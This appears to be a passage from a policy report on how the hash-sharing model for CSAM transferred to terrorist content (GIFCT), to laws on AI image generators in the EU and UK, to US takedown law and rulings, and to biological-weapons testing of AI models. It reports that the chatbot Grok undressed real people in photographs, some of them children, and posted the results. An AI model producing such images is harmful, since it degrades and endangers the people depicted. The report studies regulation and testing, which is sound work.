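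In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube launched a shared hash database, and in June 2017 they set up GIFCT around it. By the end of 2017 the companies had added 40,000 hashes.

Member companies judge what belongs in the GIFCT database, whereas a clearinghouse's analysts make that judgment for the CSAM lists. A member that finds a video computes its hash and adds it to the database with a label explaining why it belongs, and other members then check their own services for matches. GIFCT keeps no copy of the video, so its staff cannot look at it later if an entry is disputed.

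### Christchurch

On 15 March 2019 a white supremacist killed 51 worshippers at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the murders live on Facebook. In the next 24 hours Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the video. It blocked 1.2 million of these during upload, but the other 300,000 or so appeared on the site before they were removed. Users uploaded roughly one new copy a second to YouTube. Within 48 hours GIFCT's database held hashes of more than 800 visibly different versions, because people kept altering the video.

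GIFCT's rules at the time did not cover this video. They limited the database to material from groups and people the UN had sanctioned over Al-Qaeda and ISIS, and the attacker belonged to neither. Members added his footage anyway, under a new category created for it. Fink and Saltman describe this as the point when GIFCT began to admit material for what it showed as well as for who had made it.

The attack also led GIFCT to become an independent organisation. New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, joined the companies at the United Nations in September 2019 to announce the change. By then, the members had contributed more than 200,000 hashes, according to a Facebook statement quoted in the Free Press Journal. The new nonprofit began work in 2020, with the four founding companies as its board and a committee of government and civil society representatives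 to advise them. Fink and Saltman say that an independent body was better placed than other technology companies to assess applicants. But the founding companies still controlled the board, which would matter when TikTok applied.

### What members may add

GIFCT's founders had no agreed definition of terrorism, so they used the UN Security Council's 1267 sanctions list, which covers Al-Qaeda, ISIS and their associates. Governments had accepted that list for years even though they disagreed about almost every other armed group, so GIFCT had in effect picked the least disputed part of the category as its pilot case.

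This made the database easier to agree on, but also lopsided. York complained in 2022 that it still focused on Islamist groups, even though New Zealand and France had organised the Christchurch Call pledge in response to the white supremacist attack. GIFCT itself cites the counterterrorism field's "Islamist extremist-bias" as a reason for widening its rules.

It has widened them in stages:

| Stage | What members could add |
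|---|---|
| From the start | Images and videos from groups and people on the UN 1267 list |
| From 2019 | Footage that attackers made of their own violence |
| After a review in 2021 | Attackers' manifestos, branded propaganda such as PDFs, and links to pages hosting such material |

Today a member can justify an entry by citing the UN list, a particular attack, or a type of behaviour, such as glorifying terrorism. GIFCT's annual report for 2024 describes the rules as an attempt to capture severe content on which members strongly agree, but notes that their working definitions of terrorism may differ slightly.

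The 2019 change arguably made the target clearer. People who disagree about whether an armed group is terrorist can usually agree that a man filming himself shooting worshippers has done something terrible, and a reviewer can recognise the footage without knowing much about his politics. The behavioural labels are harder to apply. To decide whether a clip glorifies an attack, a reviewer may need to know who posted it and what they wrote underneath, which a hash does not record.

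### What happens after an attack

GIFCT can treat an attack as one of three kinds of incident. A *Perpetrator Content Incident* is an attack that the attackers themselves recorded. A *Digital Footprint Incident* is one where the attackers left a large online presence but no such recording. An *Incident Advisory* covers events whose facts are still unclear. The first kind opens the database to new hashes and needs approval from GIFCT's board, according to GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity*.

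An attack in San Diego in May 2026 shows the procedure. GIFCT (2026) declared a Perpetrator Content Incident at 11:18 a.m. on 19 May, when it and its members were already exchanging information. It alerted every member, informed the US government and its own advisory committee, and let members share hashes of the attackers' video and images. Each company then searched its own service and decided what to do with the copies it found. Some people had posted copies for reasons other than praising the attack. GIFCT asked members how often people were still trying to upload new versions, and closed the incident after nearly 46 hours. By then, members had added about 110 distinct items to the database.

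A similar incident two months earlier, in the Italian town of Trescore Balneario, lasted about 32 hours and produced about 45 items, according to GIFCT's *Perpetrator Content Incident Activated in Response to Violent Extremist Event* (2026). Both incidents produced far fewer items than the 800 versions of the Christchurch video. Platforms may have become better at stopping copies early, or fewer people may have wanted to spread these videos.

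Members built the procedure for a terrorist attack, but they have used it more widely. In April 2023 GIFCT activated it after a man livestreamed a shooting at a bank in Louisville, Kentucky, and in January 2024 after an attacker livestreamed a shooting at a high school in Perry, Iowa. The 2024 report describes the procedure as covering "terrorist and mass violence events", so GIFCT did not need to establish that either attacker had a political cause. These two shootings added almost nothing to the database. About 13% of its hashes at the end of 2024 came from particular attacks, or roughly 300,000, and a few attacks accounted for nearly all of them:

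| Attack | Share of hashes from attacks | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Udaipur, India, 2022 (filmed killing) | 40.38% | 121,000 |
| Christchurch, 2019 (mosques) | 30.68% | 92,000 |
| Buffalo, New York, 2022 (supermarket) | 15.63% | 47,000 |
| Halle, Germany, 2019 (synagogue) | 10.90% | 33,000 |
| Perry, Iowa, 2024 (high school) | 0.01% | 30 |
| Louisville, Kentucky, 2023 (bank) | under 0.01% | under 30 |

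GIFCT now uses the procedure much more often. Its public list shows 21 activations of all kinds from 2019 to the end of 2024, 14 in 2025, and 28 in 2026 by 10 November. Some of the increase comes from a redesign in September 2025. GIFCT's executive director, Naureen Chowdhury Fink, said the new version expanded the scope "to address a broader range of harms" (GIFCT, 2025), and the Incident Advisory is flexible by design. But activations that opened the database to attackers' footage also rose, from two in 2025 to ten in 2026. The redesign changed that category less, so attackers are probably producing more such footage, unless the board has become more willing to act.

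### What is in the database, and how much of it is wrong

At the end of 2024 the database held about 2.3 million hashes of roughly 408,000 distinct items. The hashes outnumber the items probably because members hash the same item by several methods and add slightly altered copies. About 330,000 of the items were images and 78,000 were videos. Only about 200 were PDFs, so the decision to admit written propaganda had changed the contents very little.

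Around 91% of the hashes had a behavioural label. Of those, 75.94% were labelled as glorifying terrorist acts, 16.65% as graphic violence, 5.27% as recruitment and instruction, and 2.14% as imminent and credible threats. Most entries therefore have the label that requires the most judgement. These shares do not measure how far the database has moved beyond the UN list, because an ISIS video can also glorify an attack.

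Members can record whether they agree with an entry. By the end of 2024 they had done so for about 2% of hashes, and the vast majority of these comments were favourable. This is weak evidence that the rest are correct, because the 2% were not a random sample. If one hash in a hundred were wrong, the database would contain 23,000 bad entries, and members' comments, if spread evenly, would have covered only about 460 of them.

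Old entries can also become impossible to check. Companies keep removed content for a limited time, partly because of privacy law, and then delete it. A member may withdraw the hash when it deletes the content, but it does not have to. If the hash stays, the company that added it can no longer view the original content. Another member could check the entry only if a matching file turned up on its own service.

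York argues that mistakes in the database spread across the internet because many companies use the same entries. The logic is sound, but her examples do not show how often this happens. In one, a platform removed a satirical picture of the Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah under a rainbow flag because it contained the face of a designated terrorist. That was a bad decision, but York does not trace it to GIFCT's database. She also cites Syrian Archive, a group that preserves evidence of war crimes, which counted at least 206,077 videos documenting rights violations that became unavailable on YouTube between 2011 and May 2019. The count begins more than five years before the database existed, so other causes must account for some of the losses, and perhaps most. Still, the figure suggests how much evidence is at risk when platforms remove violent footage without considering who filmed it and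 why.

GIFCT's main defence is that adding a hash to the database does not itself remove any content. Each company decides whether to use the database and what to do about a match, and hashes contain no information about users. This is a fair answer to the charge of central censorship, but dividing the decision between companies means that someone whose video disappears may find nobody to hold accountable. The company that added the hash did not remove the video, and the company that removed it may have relied on another's judgement, which small platforms with few moderators have a strong incentive to do.

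### WIRED's investigation and what has changed since

In a 2024 investigation, WIRED reported that GIFCT's board had not approved TikTok's application to join, that GIFCT did not disclose removals, that a pop song had got into the database, and that GIFCT had not carried out recommendations from a human rights assessment it had commissioned.

The TikTok decision was awkward because GIFCT had become independent partly to stop companies vetting each other, yet YouTube and Meta, which compete with TikTok for viewers, sat on its board. The decision also left a very large video platform outside a system that depends on platforms recognising the same videos. TikTok joined in 2025.

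GIFCT has also acted on at least one of the human rights recommendations. The assessment, published in 2021, had advised opening the board to companies other than the founders. In late 2025 members elected the chat service Discord and the livestreaming site Twitch to serve for 2026, and GIFCT's *2025* (2025), its review of the year, presents this as the recommendation put into practice. It took four years, and the change is smaller than it sounds. Meta, Microsoft and YouTube keep three of the five seats without having to stand for election, according to GIFCT's *Governance*, while the other two are up for election every year. (Twitter, now X, no longer has a seat.)

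Disclosure has improved less. The annual report for 2024 explains why members delete hashes, for example after a review or because a group has started using an image differently, but it gives no number of deletions and mentions only a "slight reduction" in the total. It also omits the number of posts that companies took down after a match. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell how much good or harm the database does.

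In 2024 START, a terrorism research consortium, led a review of the database with member companies and experts from six government and civil society organisations. GIFCT promised to carry out the review's recommendations during 2025. Only members that have signed an agreement can access the database, so the public still cannot check it for mistaken entries like the pop song.

GIFCT is changing its advisory arrangements again. Civil society representatives have held most of the seats on the existing committee, and its chair always comes from outside government, but the committee only advises the board. GIFCT's *News* announced a new way of working with outsiders in October 2026 and a new Independent Advisory Council in November. The important question is whether the new council can inspect entries and have them removed.

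GIFCT's critics have conceded that some coordination between companies is better than none, and the case of the Christchurch video supports that view. Without a shared list, each company would have had to find and judge hundreds of altered versions by itself, and the smallest companies would have taken the longest.

### An AI company joins

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also joined in 2025, as did Snap, Roblox, GitHub, SoundCloud and 4D Hype. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) says the new members extend its reach into AI, gaming, audio and software development.

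An AI developer could check the pictures that users upload to its chatbot against a database like this, as social networks do. It could also search its training data for known propaganda, much as Amazon searched for CSAM. If it has an image generator, it could check whether the outputs closely resemble listed images. When GIFCT declares an incident, the developer could look for any account the attacker had and find out whether its model had helped them.

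But the database is poorly suited to chatbots. It consists almost entirely of pictures and videos, whereas chatbots mainly write new text. If someone asks for help planning an attack, there is no earlier copy to compare the request with.

GIFCT's discussions of AI have mostly covered other measures. At its *2025 Annual Member Forum* (2025), a panel that included Anthropic discussed building safeguards into models during training and monitoring them after release. *GIFCT’s 2025 Working Groups Deliver Multistakeholder Outputs Progressing Safety Efforts Online* (Charley G., 2026) describes a group that mapped how extremists use AI to recruit and to prepare for violence, and collected good practice for AI safety products. Such contacts may be more useful to Anthropic than the hashes.

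In 2026 GIFCT started another group, for "moving beyond hashing", which works on audio, the sharing of web links, and "user journey mapping", the study of how people move between services. This could help with a problem the companies noticed in 2015, that recruiters change platforms. It would also weaken one of GIFCT's best assurances, that a hash describes a file and involves no user data, because it is hard to study someone's path across several services without learning about the person. GIFCT says the group will keep legal and ethical safeguards.

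### Which parts carried over

The matching technique transferred easily to terrorist content because it does not depend on what a picture shows, but decisions about which images to put on the list became less reliable.

Voluntary membership has grown too, from four companies in 2017 to 33 at the end of 2024 and 44 by November 2026, according to GIFCT (2026). To join, a company must ban terrorist activity in its rules, handle appeals, publish regular transparency reports and publicly commit to human rights. During 2024, four platforms published their first transparency report while working towards membership. This benefit has little to do with hashes, and an AI safety body with similar entry conditions might achieve something like it.

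The crisis procedure has also proved reusable, although it did not come from the CSAM system. Members improvised it for a single attack, and it has since worked for shootings with quite different motives. It requires little agreement about what terrorism is. Someone has to notice that violent footage is spreading, and the board, which is small enough to act quickly, has to approve a response.

The definition used for child abuse images did not carry over to terrorist content. GIFCT began with the UN's list and then added its own rules, which now cover some violence that many people would not call terrorism.

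The legal basis is also much weaker. In the United States, sanctions law stops platforms from hosting certain groups, but York notes that no law stops an individual from discussing the merits of the Iranian Revolutionary Guard, which the US has sanctioned. She argues that many company policies on extremism came from public and political pressure and have little or no basis in law. In the UK, Ofcom's recommendation that services use hash matching for terrorist content now adds some legal weight. But GIFCT labels content under its own rules, not British criminal law, so a match with its database would not by itself show that a post is illegal in Britain.

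GIFCT has no equivalent of the clearinghouses that check CSAM, and little in its budget suggests that it could become one. It spent about $3.3 million in 2024, including $183,753 on incident response and the database combined, though some of the staff time may appear under other headings. No one outside the membership has the authority to examine entries and order corrections. York contrasts this with the CSAM databases, which she says do have outside oversight. The contrast is real but easy to overstate. The public cannot inspect CSAM lists either, but the people who compile them are separate from the companies that use them.

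Tech Against Terrorism, which used to help GIFCT prepare applicants for membership, runs its own hash list that comes closer to the CSAM model. It uses people and machine learning to classify terrorist material, and it keeps that material in an archive so staff can go back to a file when someone questions an entry. The organisation has hashed 213,512 pieces of content from the 53,990 files in the archive. It says lists of terrorist content remain small compared with those for CSAM because terrorist content varies more and depends more on context, and because work on CSAM has had decades of legal backing and investment. Its archive has about one-eighth as many files as GIFCT's database has distinct items. Careful checking may account for some of that gap, and a database that relied on such checking would probably grow more slowly.

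## Rules for AI systems that generate sexual abuse imagery

Hash lists, which identify known images, do little to stop a generator that can make a new picture for every request. In 2026 the EU and the UK passed laws aimed at the systems that make sexual abuse imagery as well as at the imagery itself.

The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on the British law, describes offenders who take an off-the-shelf image model, train it further on abuse material or on pictures of one particular child, and sell the result to other offenders. The IWF found an anonymous web page with links to models that could reproduce the likenesses of 128 named victims. (A model is itself a file, so a hosting company could search for exact copies of a known bad one, but a little further training would defeat the match.)

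Hash matching still works on content that users upload to a model. Anthropic (2026) says it uses hash matching and classifiers to find CSAM in user uploads. It reported 5,005 pieces of content to NCMEC in the second half of 2025.

### What the counts measure

The IWF identified 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, nearly three times the half-yearly average for 2025, when it identified 4,512 in the full year. The number of videos has grown faster. The UK factsheet reports 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos for 2025, a rise of 26,385%, which means the IWF had found 13 the year before.

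These figures count only what the IWF's analysts found and judged to be criminal. They exclude images that their makers never shared, images in places the analysts cannot access, and AI images realistic enough for an analyst to mistake for photographs, which becomes more likely as the models improve. The totals also depend on how hard the IWF looks, and they don't measure how many offenders there are or how many real children's faces appear. A rise this steep probably reflects a real increase, but it doesn't show how much of this material exists.

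### The two EU prohibitions

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans to Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Both took effect on 2 December 2026. Article 5(1)(bb) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate CSAM, which for this purpose includes wholly synthetic material. Article 5(1)(ba), the provision on NCII, covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent. The amended text in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Prohibited AI Practices* requires the consent to be explicit and specific to that generation or manipulation.

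Neither provision bans image generators in general. A company that puts a system on the EU market breaks the law if it intends the system to make such material. It also breaks the law, whatever it intended, if all of the following hold:

1. The system's design, training, capabilities or features make such material a reasonably foreseeable outcome.
2. The outcome is reproducible, which presumably means that a tester can get it again and that it was more than a single freak result.
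3. Users can get it without significant technical modification of the system.
4. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the outcome reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

People and businesses that use a system break the law only if they use it for the purpose of making such material. An illustrator can lawfully use a generator with weak safeguards to draw landscapes, even if the company that supplied it has broken the law. The illustrator also does not break the ban if the generator produces something forbidden by accident.

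The table applies these rules to some typical cases. The results are judgements, since no regulator has yet decided a case.

| System | Likely result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An app sold for undressing people in photographs | Breaks the ban | The provider intends it |
| A general chatbot that undresses people when users ask | Breaks the ban | Foreseeable, reproducible and unguarded |
| The same chatbot with filters that stop nearly every attempt | Probably complies | Depends on whether the filters are adequate and the provider fixes reported gaps |
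| A downloadable model that offenders retrain on abuse images | Unclear | Depends on whether retraining is a "significant technical modification" |

The last case matters most for CSAM because the offenders described in the UK factsheet work this way. A few hours of extra training on a home computer takes little effort but greatly changes what the model can do, and the regulation does not specify whether the effort or the change in capability makes a modification significant. A company cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, but the regulation's preamble says corrective measures should be reasonable for the way a company released its system, and gives open-source release as an example.

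In Britain, section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer a "CSA image-generator", meaning anything made or adapted for creating sexual images of children. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The offence did not come into force when the Act became law. According to the factsheet, it will not criminalise AI developers, since the target is the offender who adapts a model. Section 72 therefore covers an offender who retrains even a well-guarded model, but a developer who releases a careless product can break EU law without committing the British offence.

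### A general test of model safety

The four conditions in the second half of the EU test are not specific to sexual content, and they would still make sense if a legislature replaced "child sexual abuse material" with "instructions for making a pathogen". They cover whether a bad outcome is foreseeable, whether users can bring it about repeatedly, and whether the developer has done enough to prevent it. The EU has put a general standard of care for AI models into law through a ban that few politicians would oppose, which should encourage anyone who hopes that regulating a widely agreed harm will lead to rules for disputed ones.

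The rule will be harder to apply than to draft. Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the outcome, but the preamble accepts safeguards that match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Neither passage gives an acceptable failure rate. A filter that stops 99.9% of attempts would still let through a thousand images if users made a million attempts. It would greatly reduce the harm, but a judge might hesitate to call it reliable.

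Showing that a system's safeguards rarely fail takes many tests. If a tester makes *n* independent attempts to get abuse imagery from the system and none succeeds, the tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than 1 in 100,000 attempts would succeed therefore takes about 300,000 attempts, all unsuccessful. Even then, the result applies only to requests like those in the test, and people who want abuse images will look for requests that weren't tested.

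A state-of-the-art standard also changes over time. If every developer has weak filters, a weak filter may be enough to comply, and a filter that passed in 2026 may fail in 2027 because a competitor has built a better one. This could be useful to a regulator, who would not have to rewrite the rule each time the technology improves.

The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities will both apply the test. The AI Office has exclusive responsibility for systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, such as a big developer's own chatbot, with some exceptions such as AI in regulated products. It is also solely responsible for AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities in the 27 member countries handle the rest, including small undressing apps built on another company's model. The authorities with the fewest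 AI specialists will therefore often handle the apps that most obviously break the law.

The AI Office can order a company to give it access to a system and explain how it works, inspect the company's premises, make it keep records, and bring in outside experts. A national authority that suspects a company that the AI Office supervises can ask the office to investigate, and the office must say within four months whether it will act. The fine for breaking either ban is up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Most of these substantial powers also apply to the other duties that the AI Office enforces. It is unclear whether the office has the staff to run tests on the scale just described, and the regulation provides for "adequate resources" without specifying an amount.

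### Testing that may itself be a crime

A developer who tests whether a model can make child sexual abuse material (CSAM) by asking it to do so will have made CSAM if the model complies. In the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* of November 2025, the Home Office acknowledged that the law blocked companies from running such tests or exposed them to significant legal risk if they did. As a result, companies could not tell when their safeguards failed or check that a repair had worked. The stronger the consensus against a harm, the more likely legislators are to have banned all activity involving it, including work that would help prevent it.

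In the UK, the Act lets the Home Secretary make regulations that give licensed testers a defence against the relevant offences. According to the memorandum, they may test whether a technology was made or adapted to create prohibited material, or could be used to do so. The government can attach conditions to a licence, suspend or withdraw it, and charge testers for the cost of running the scheme. It can also make breaching a condition a crime punishable by at most a fine. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but they do not vote on individual licences.

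The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that the government wanted technology companies and child safety charities to test models before release. Some campaigners told the BBC that more was needed. The scheme is clearly limited because it permits testing but does not require it. It also authorises nobody until ministers have made the regulations and chosen the testers.

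The scheme first covered only CSAM generators. In November 2025, while Parliament was considering it, the government widened it to extreme pornography and NCII, as the Home Office minister explained in his *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025). Ministers can also change the list of offences by further regulations, though again only with the approval of both Houses. The November change is a small but clear example of transfer, because the legal problem was the same for all three kinds of image and one solution could address them all.

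In the EU, the ban on CSAM systems does not apply where national law recognises a "without right" defence. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of police investigations and of "red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) done to check compliance with the ban. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) describes the defence as limited. It also varies between member states because it depends on national law. The AI Act cannot protect testers from prosecution under their own country's criminal law, and the preamble leaves such prosecutions open. A developer may therefore have to show that its safeguards work in all 27 member states but be free to test them properly in only some.

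The United States had no equivalent of the British licence when developers there began making public commitments on the subject in 2024. Developers can reduce the legal risk of testing by checking separately whether a model can draw children and whether it can draw adult pornography, without ever requesting the combination. A model that can do both may be able to combine them. But this method tests only what the model might be able to do, and gives little evidence of whether it would keep refusing a persistent user.

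### What developers have promised

Eleven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, have signed up to Safety by Design, a set of voluntary commitments drawn up by the child protection nonprofit Thorn and the organisation All Tech Is Human. The companies promise to keep abuse material out of their training data, test models for child safety before release, and keep looking for misuse afterwards. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) collects the companies' accounts of their progress from April 2024 to April 2025. Thorn did not audit these accounts, and companies could either answer a survey or point to reports they had already published.

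On training data, the most concrete findings were these:

| Company | What it reported |
|---|---|
| Google | Found CSAM in training datasets in 2025, before training, and reported it to NCMEC |
| Mistral AI | Checked 100% of its datasets and removed all nudity, but did not disclose how accurate its classifiers are |
| Metaphysic | Checked 100% of its datasets, which come from film studios, and found none |
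| Anthropic | Was still setting up hash matching for its training data; released no models that produce images, video or audio |
| Meta | Filters its datasets, except those that people have fully reviewed or that come from platforms with their own screening |

These are measures of effort, and a company can check all its data and still release a model that makes abuse images, because the model can combine lawful pictures of children with lawful pornography. The promise to clean training data also does little about companies that distribute other people's models. Civitai hosts models that its users upload and trains none of its own, so it had no datasets to clean, and Portnoff and Simpson recorded no gap between its promises on training data and its actions.

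Meta's exception has a different weakness. Meta decides which platforms to trust partly from their public statements about screening, so its own filtering depends on those statements being accurate. Google's finding is reassuring in that the filter caught something, but Google gave no number.

Voluntary commitments bind only the companies that make them. xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, was not among the eleven.

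### Grok in January 2026

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that Grok would edit photographs of other people to undress them or put them in bikinis, and post the results in public replies. Some of the pictures showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 of children. The estimate for children is more than three times the Internet Watch Foundation's count for the following six months, though the campaign group used a much broader definition than the criminal law does.

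Several authorities acted within weeks:

| Authority | Power | Action in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocking of online services | Blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January, and later restored access |
| Ofcom | Online Safety Act | Opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January |
| California's attorney general | State law | Opened an investigation on 14 January and sent xAI a demand to stop on 16 January |
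| European Commission | Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms | Ordered X to keep its documents on 8 January and opened formal proceedings on 26 January |

X restricted the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January. Five days later it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Reuters reporters still got sexualised images out of Grok in early February. Public anger, the threat of investigation and the two national blocks coincided, so it is hard to say which led X to act.

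The governments that acted fastest used the bluntest power, blocking every user in order to stop some of them. Ofcom and the Commission had more precise powers, but these applied to a social network. Ofcom could investigate whether X had assessed the risk to its users and removed illegal pictures quickly enough. It could not investigate images that people made with the separate Grok service, because the Online Safety Act does not cover every kind of chatbot. If Grok had sent its pictures privately to the people who asked for them instead of posting them on X, Ofcom would have had far fewer grounds to act.

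The episode exposed the same gap in the EU, where the Commission's yearly review of the AI Act found that the existing bans did not cover systems that generate NCII or CSAM, according to the Portuguese government's summary, *Comissão Europeia publica relatório anual sobre a revisão das proibições*. On 17 February, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU countries to discuss banning sexual deepfakes, AI-generated CSAM* that member states were preparing to discuss new bans, with growing political support but also legal concerns about scope and timing. Negotiators reached a provisional deal in early May, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). The regulation followed in July and the bans took effect in December.

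The EU went from first discussion to a binding rule in under ten months, which is very quick by its standards. It helped that supporters could add the bans to an AI Act amendment bill that was already under negotiation. In Britain, the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance in October on new offences that cover undressing tools.

The new EU ban would nonetheless miss many of the pictures that caused the outcry and persuaded legislators to act. It covers pictures of exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit activity. The preamble excludes realistic pictures of partly undressed people whose intimate parts do not show, in part so that shops can offer virtual fitting rooms. Putting a colleague in a bikini without her consent is humiliating, but under this provision it is lawful to sell a system that makes such a picture. The legislators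 drew the line where a regulator could apply it.

### Taking images down

American law concentrates on publication. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish NCII, including realistic AI-made images. It also requires platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown or someone acting for them, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The criminal ban took effect immediately, but platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process, so the 48-hour rule was not yet in force when Grok was posting its images.

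Congress put the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, in charge of enforcing the removal duty and extended its authority to nonprofit platforms for this purpose. The FTC can seek civil penalties from a platform that ignores removal requests. Unlike a clearinghouse, it does not assess images or keep a list of them. The Act sets no rules for how companies build or test image generators.

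StopNCII, a free service run by the British charity SWGfL, lets victims act before an image spreads. The victim selects the picture on her own phone or computer, which calculates the hash, so the picture never leaves her device. StopNCII passes the hash to participating companies, which look for matches on their services. This protects victims' privacy much more than a system that requires them to show the image to strangers. Ofcom's recommendation that platforms use hash matching for intimate images should make such lists of hashes more useful.

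Because of this privacy, nobody at StopNCII can check what a hash represents, so the companies have to judge each match when they find it. Analysts at NCMEC, by contrast, review a CSAM image before they list it. StopNCII also cannot help a victim who does not have a copy of the fake. Each fake needs its own hash, and someone with an undressing app can make fakes faster than a victim can hash them.

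Neither a platform nor a list can determine consent from the image alone. A couple may have made a video together and agreed to keep it private. An adult performer may have agreed to publication on only one site. The TAKE IT DOWN Act handles the first case sensibly, because it does not treat consent to making an image as consent to publishing it. In other cases, a platform has 48 hours to act and only the requester's good-faith statement to go on. The Act protects a platform that removes an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful, and has no specific penalty for a false request, so a cautious company will remove almost everything it is asked to remove.

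Free speech groups object that people will use the Act's removal process to get rid of lawful material, including journalism and satire. The criminal part of the Act makes an exception for matters of public concern, but the removal part does not. Critics gained another argument in March 2025, when Trump told Congress that he would use the bill for himself because nobody was treated worse online. Most mockery of politicians contains no nudity and falls outside the Act, but a company with thousands of requests and two days for each may not examine every one carefully.

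The EU tried to avoid judging satire by using realism as the test. Its ban excludes images of cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, whatever their purpose. It covers a convincing nude of a head of state, even if the setting is absurd and everyone gets the joke, because the test is whether the person's face, voice or body is believable. ControlAI's definition of a deepfake, by contrast, exempted satire as such. The EU rule is easier to apply, since a tester can judge whether a body looks real without deciding whether a joke is political, but it takes away a form of mockery that some satirists would defend. The EU also expects anyone who sells a system for making intimate images of real people to reliably collect and demonstrate those people's consent. A ticked box from the person uploading the photograph would hardly be enough.

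### Synthetic images in American courts

The US Supreme Court excluded CSAM from free speech protection because a child is abused in making it. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down a ban on images that merely appeared to show children, because no child had taken part. Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower law against obscene images of child sexual abuse, real or not. Obscenity, an old exception to free speech protection, covers extreme sexual material without serious value. But the Court had ruled in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that a person may keep obscene material at home.

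These rulings did not clearly cover the case of Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man. Police arrested him in 2024 over thousands of realistic images of young children that he had made by modifying the AI image generator Stable Diffusion, according to PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected*. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing the images and with sending some to a minor. The district judge dismissed the possession charge and let the other three proceed, according to Newser's *Appeal Asks*.

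On 25 August 2026 the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit unanimously agreed. LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reports the court's reasoning that *Stanley* and *Ashcroft* controlled the case and that the Supreme Court had already rejected every reason the government gave for punishing possession. Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026) reports that one judge wrote separately that courts would benefit from new Supreme Court guidance, given how technology has changed.

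The ruling is narrower than the headlines suggested. It protects keeping such images at home, and only where they show no particular child. The position in the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, is roughly this:

| Material | Sharing it | Keeping it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Images of real children's abuse | Crime | Crime |
| Obscene synthetic images of no real child | Crime | Protected |
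| Synthetic images of no real child that are not obscene | Protected | Protected |

Other courts have upheld convictions under the 2003 law. Counsel Stack's *United States v. Eddie Seaton* reports that the Eighth Circuit, in a case about obscene anime images, held that the First Amendment does not protect obscenity whether the children in it are real or fictional. That defendant had received the images, so the ruling does not directly contradict *Anderegg*. The Eighth Circuit had earlier refused to strike down the possession offence as a whole. The Seventh Circuit also left most of that offence standing, and held only that the government could not apply it to Anderegg's images at home. A further appeal would give the Supreme Court a chance to decide how far *Stanley* reaches.

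In Britain, making, possessing or distributing AI-made abuse images is already a crime, according to the UK factsheet. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) argues that the constitutional rules behind *Anderegg* have no real counterpart in British law. A man in London can go to prison for keeping an image that a man in Milwaukee may lawfully keep at home. The IWF and its American partners can still agree to remove such an image from websites, because platforms may take down lawful material and sharing obscene images is a crime in both countries.

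*Anderegg* concerns a person's possession of images at home. It does not decide whether a legislature may require a company to put safeguards on an image generator, so an American version of the EU rule might survive where a possession charge would not. Prosecutors face a more immediate difficulty. When most abuse images were photographs, a realistic picture of a child was good evidence that the child existed. As such pictures become weaker evidence, a prosecutor who cannot identify the child may have to prove that the child is real.

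## Testing AI models for help with biological weapons

Hardly anyone defends biological weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention has banned them since 1975. They are only partly an unambiguous harm, however, because experts disagree about how much AI would help someone make one. Developers and governments could agree at once on what they wanted to prevent, but they had to invent ways to measure how much AI adds to the danger.

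### Exams and expert judges

Testing begins with a *threat model*, an account of who might misuse a system, how, and with what result. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) breaks chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk into a hazard (a model with dangerous abilities), an event (the release of a weapon) and a consequence (mass injury and death). A developer can test for the hazard before any event occurs. But the same abilities are useful in medical research, so a developer that finds them must still decide what to do about them.

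Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the model's safety tests, describes two threat models and a capability threshold for each. A model reaches the first threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it to catastrophic effect. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new type of weapon.

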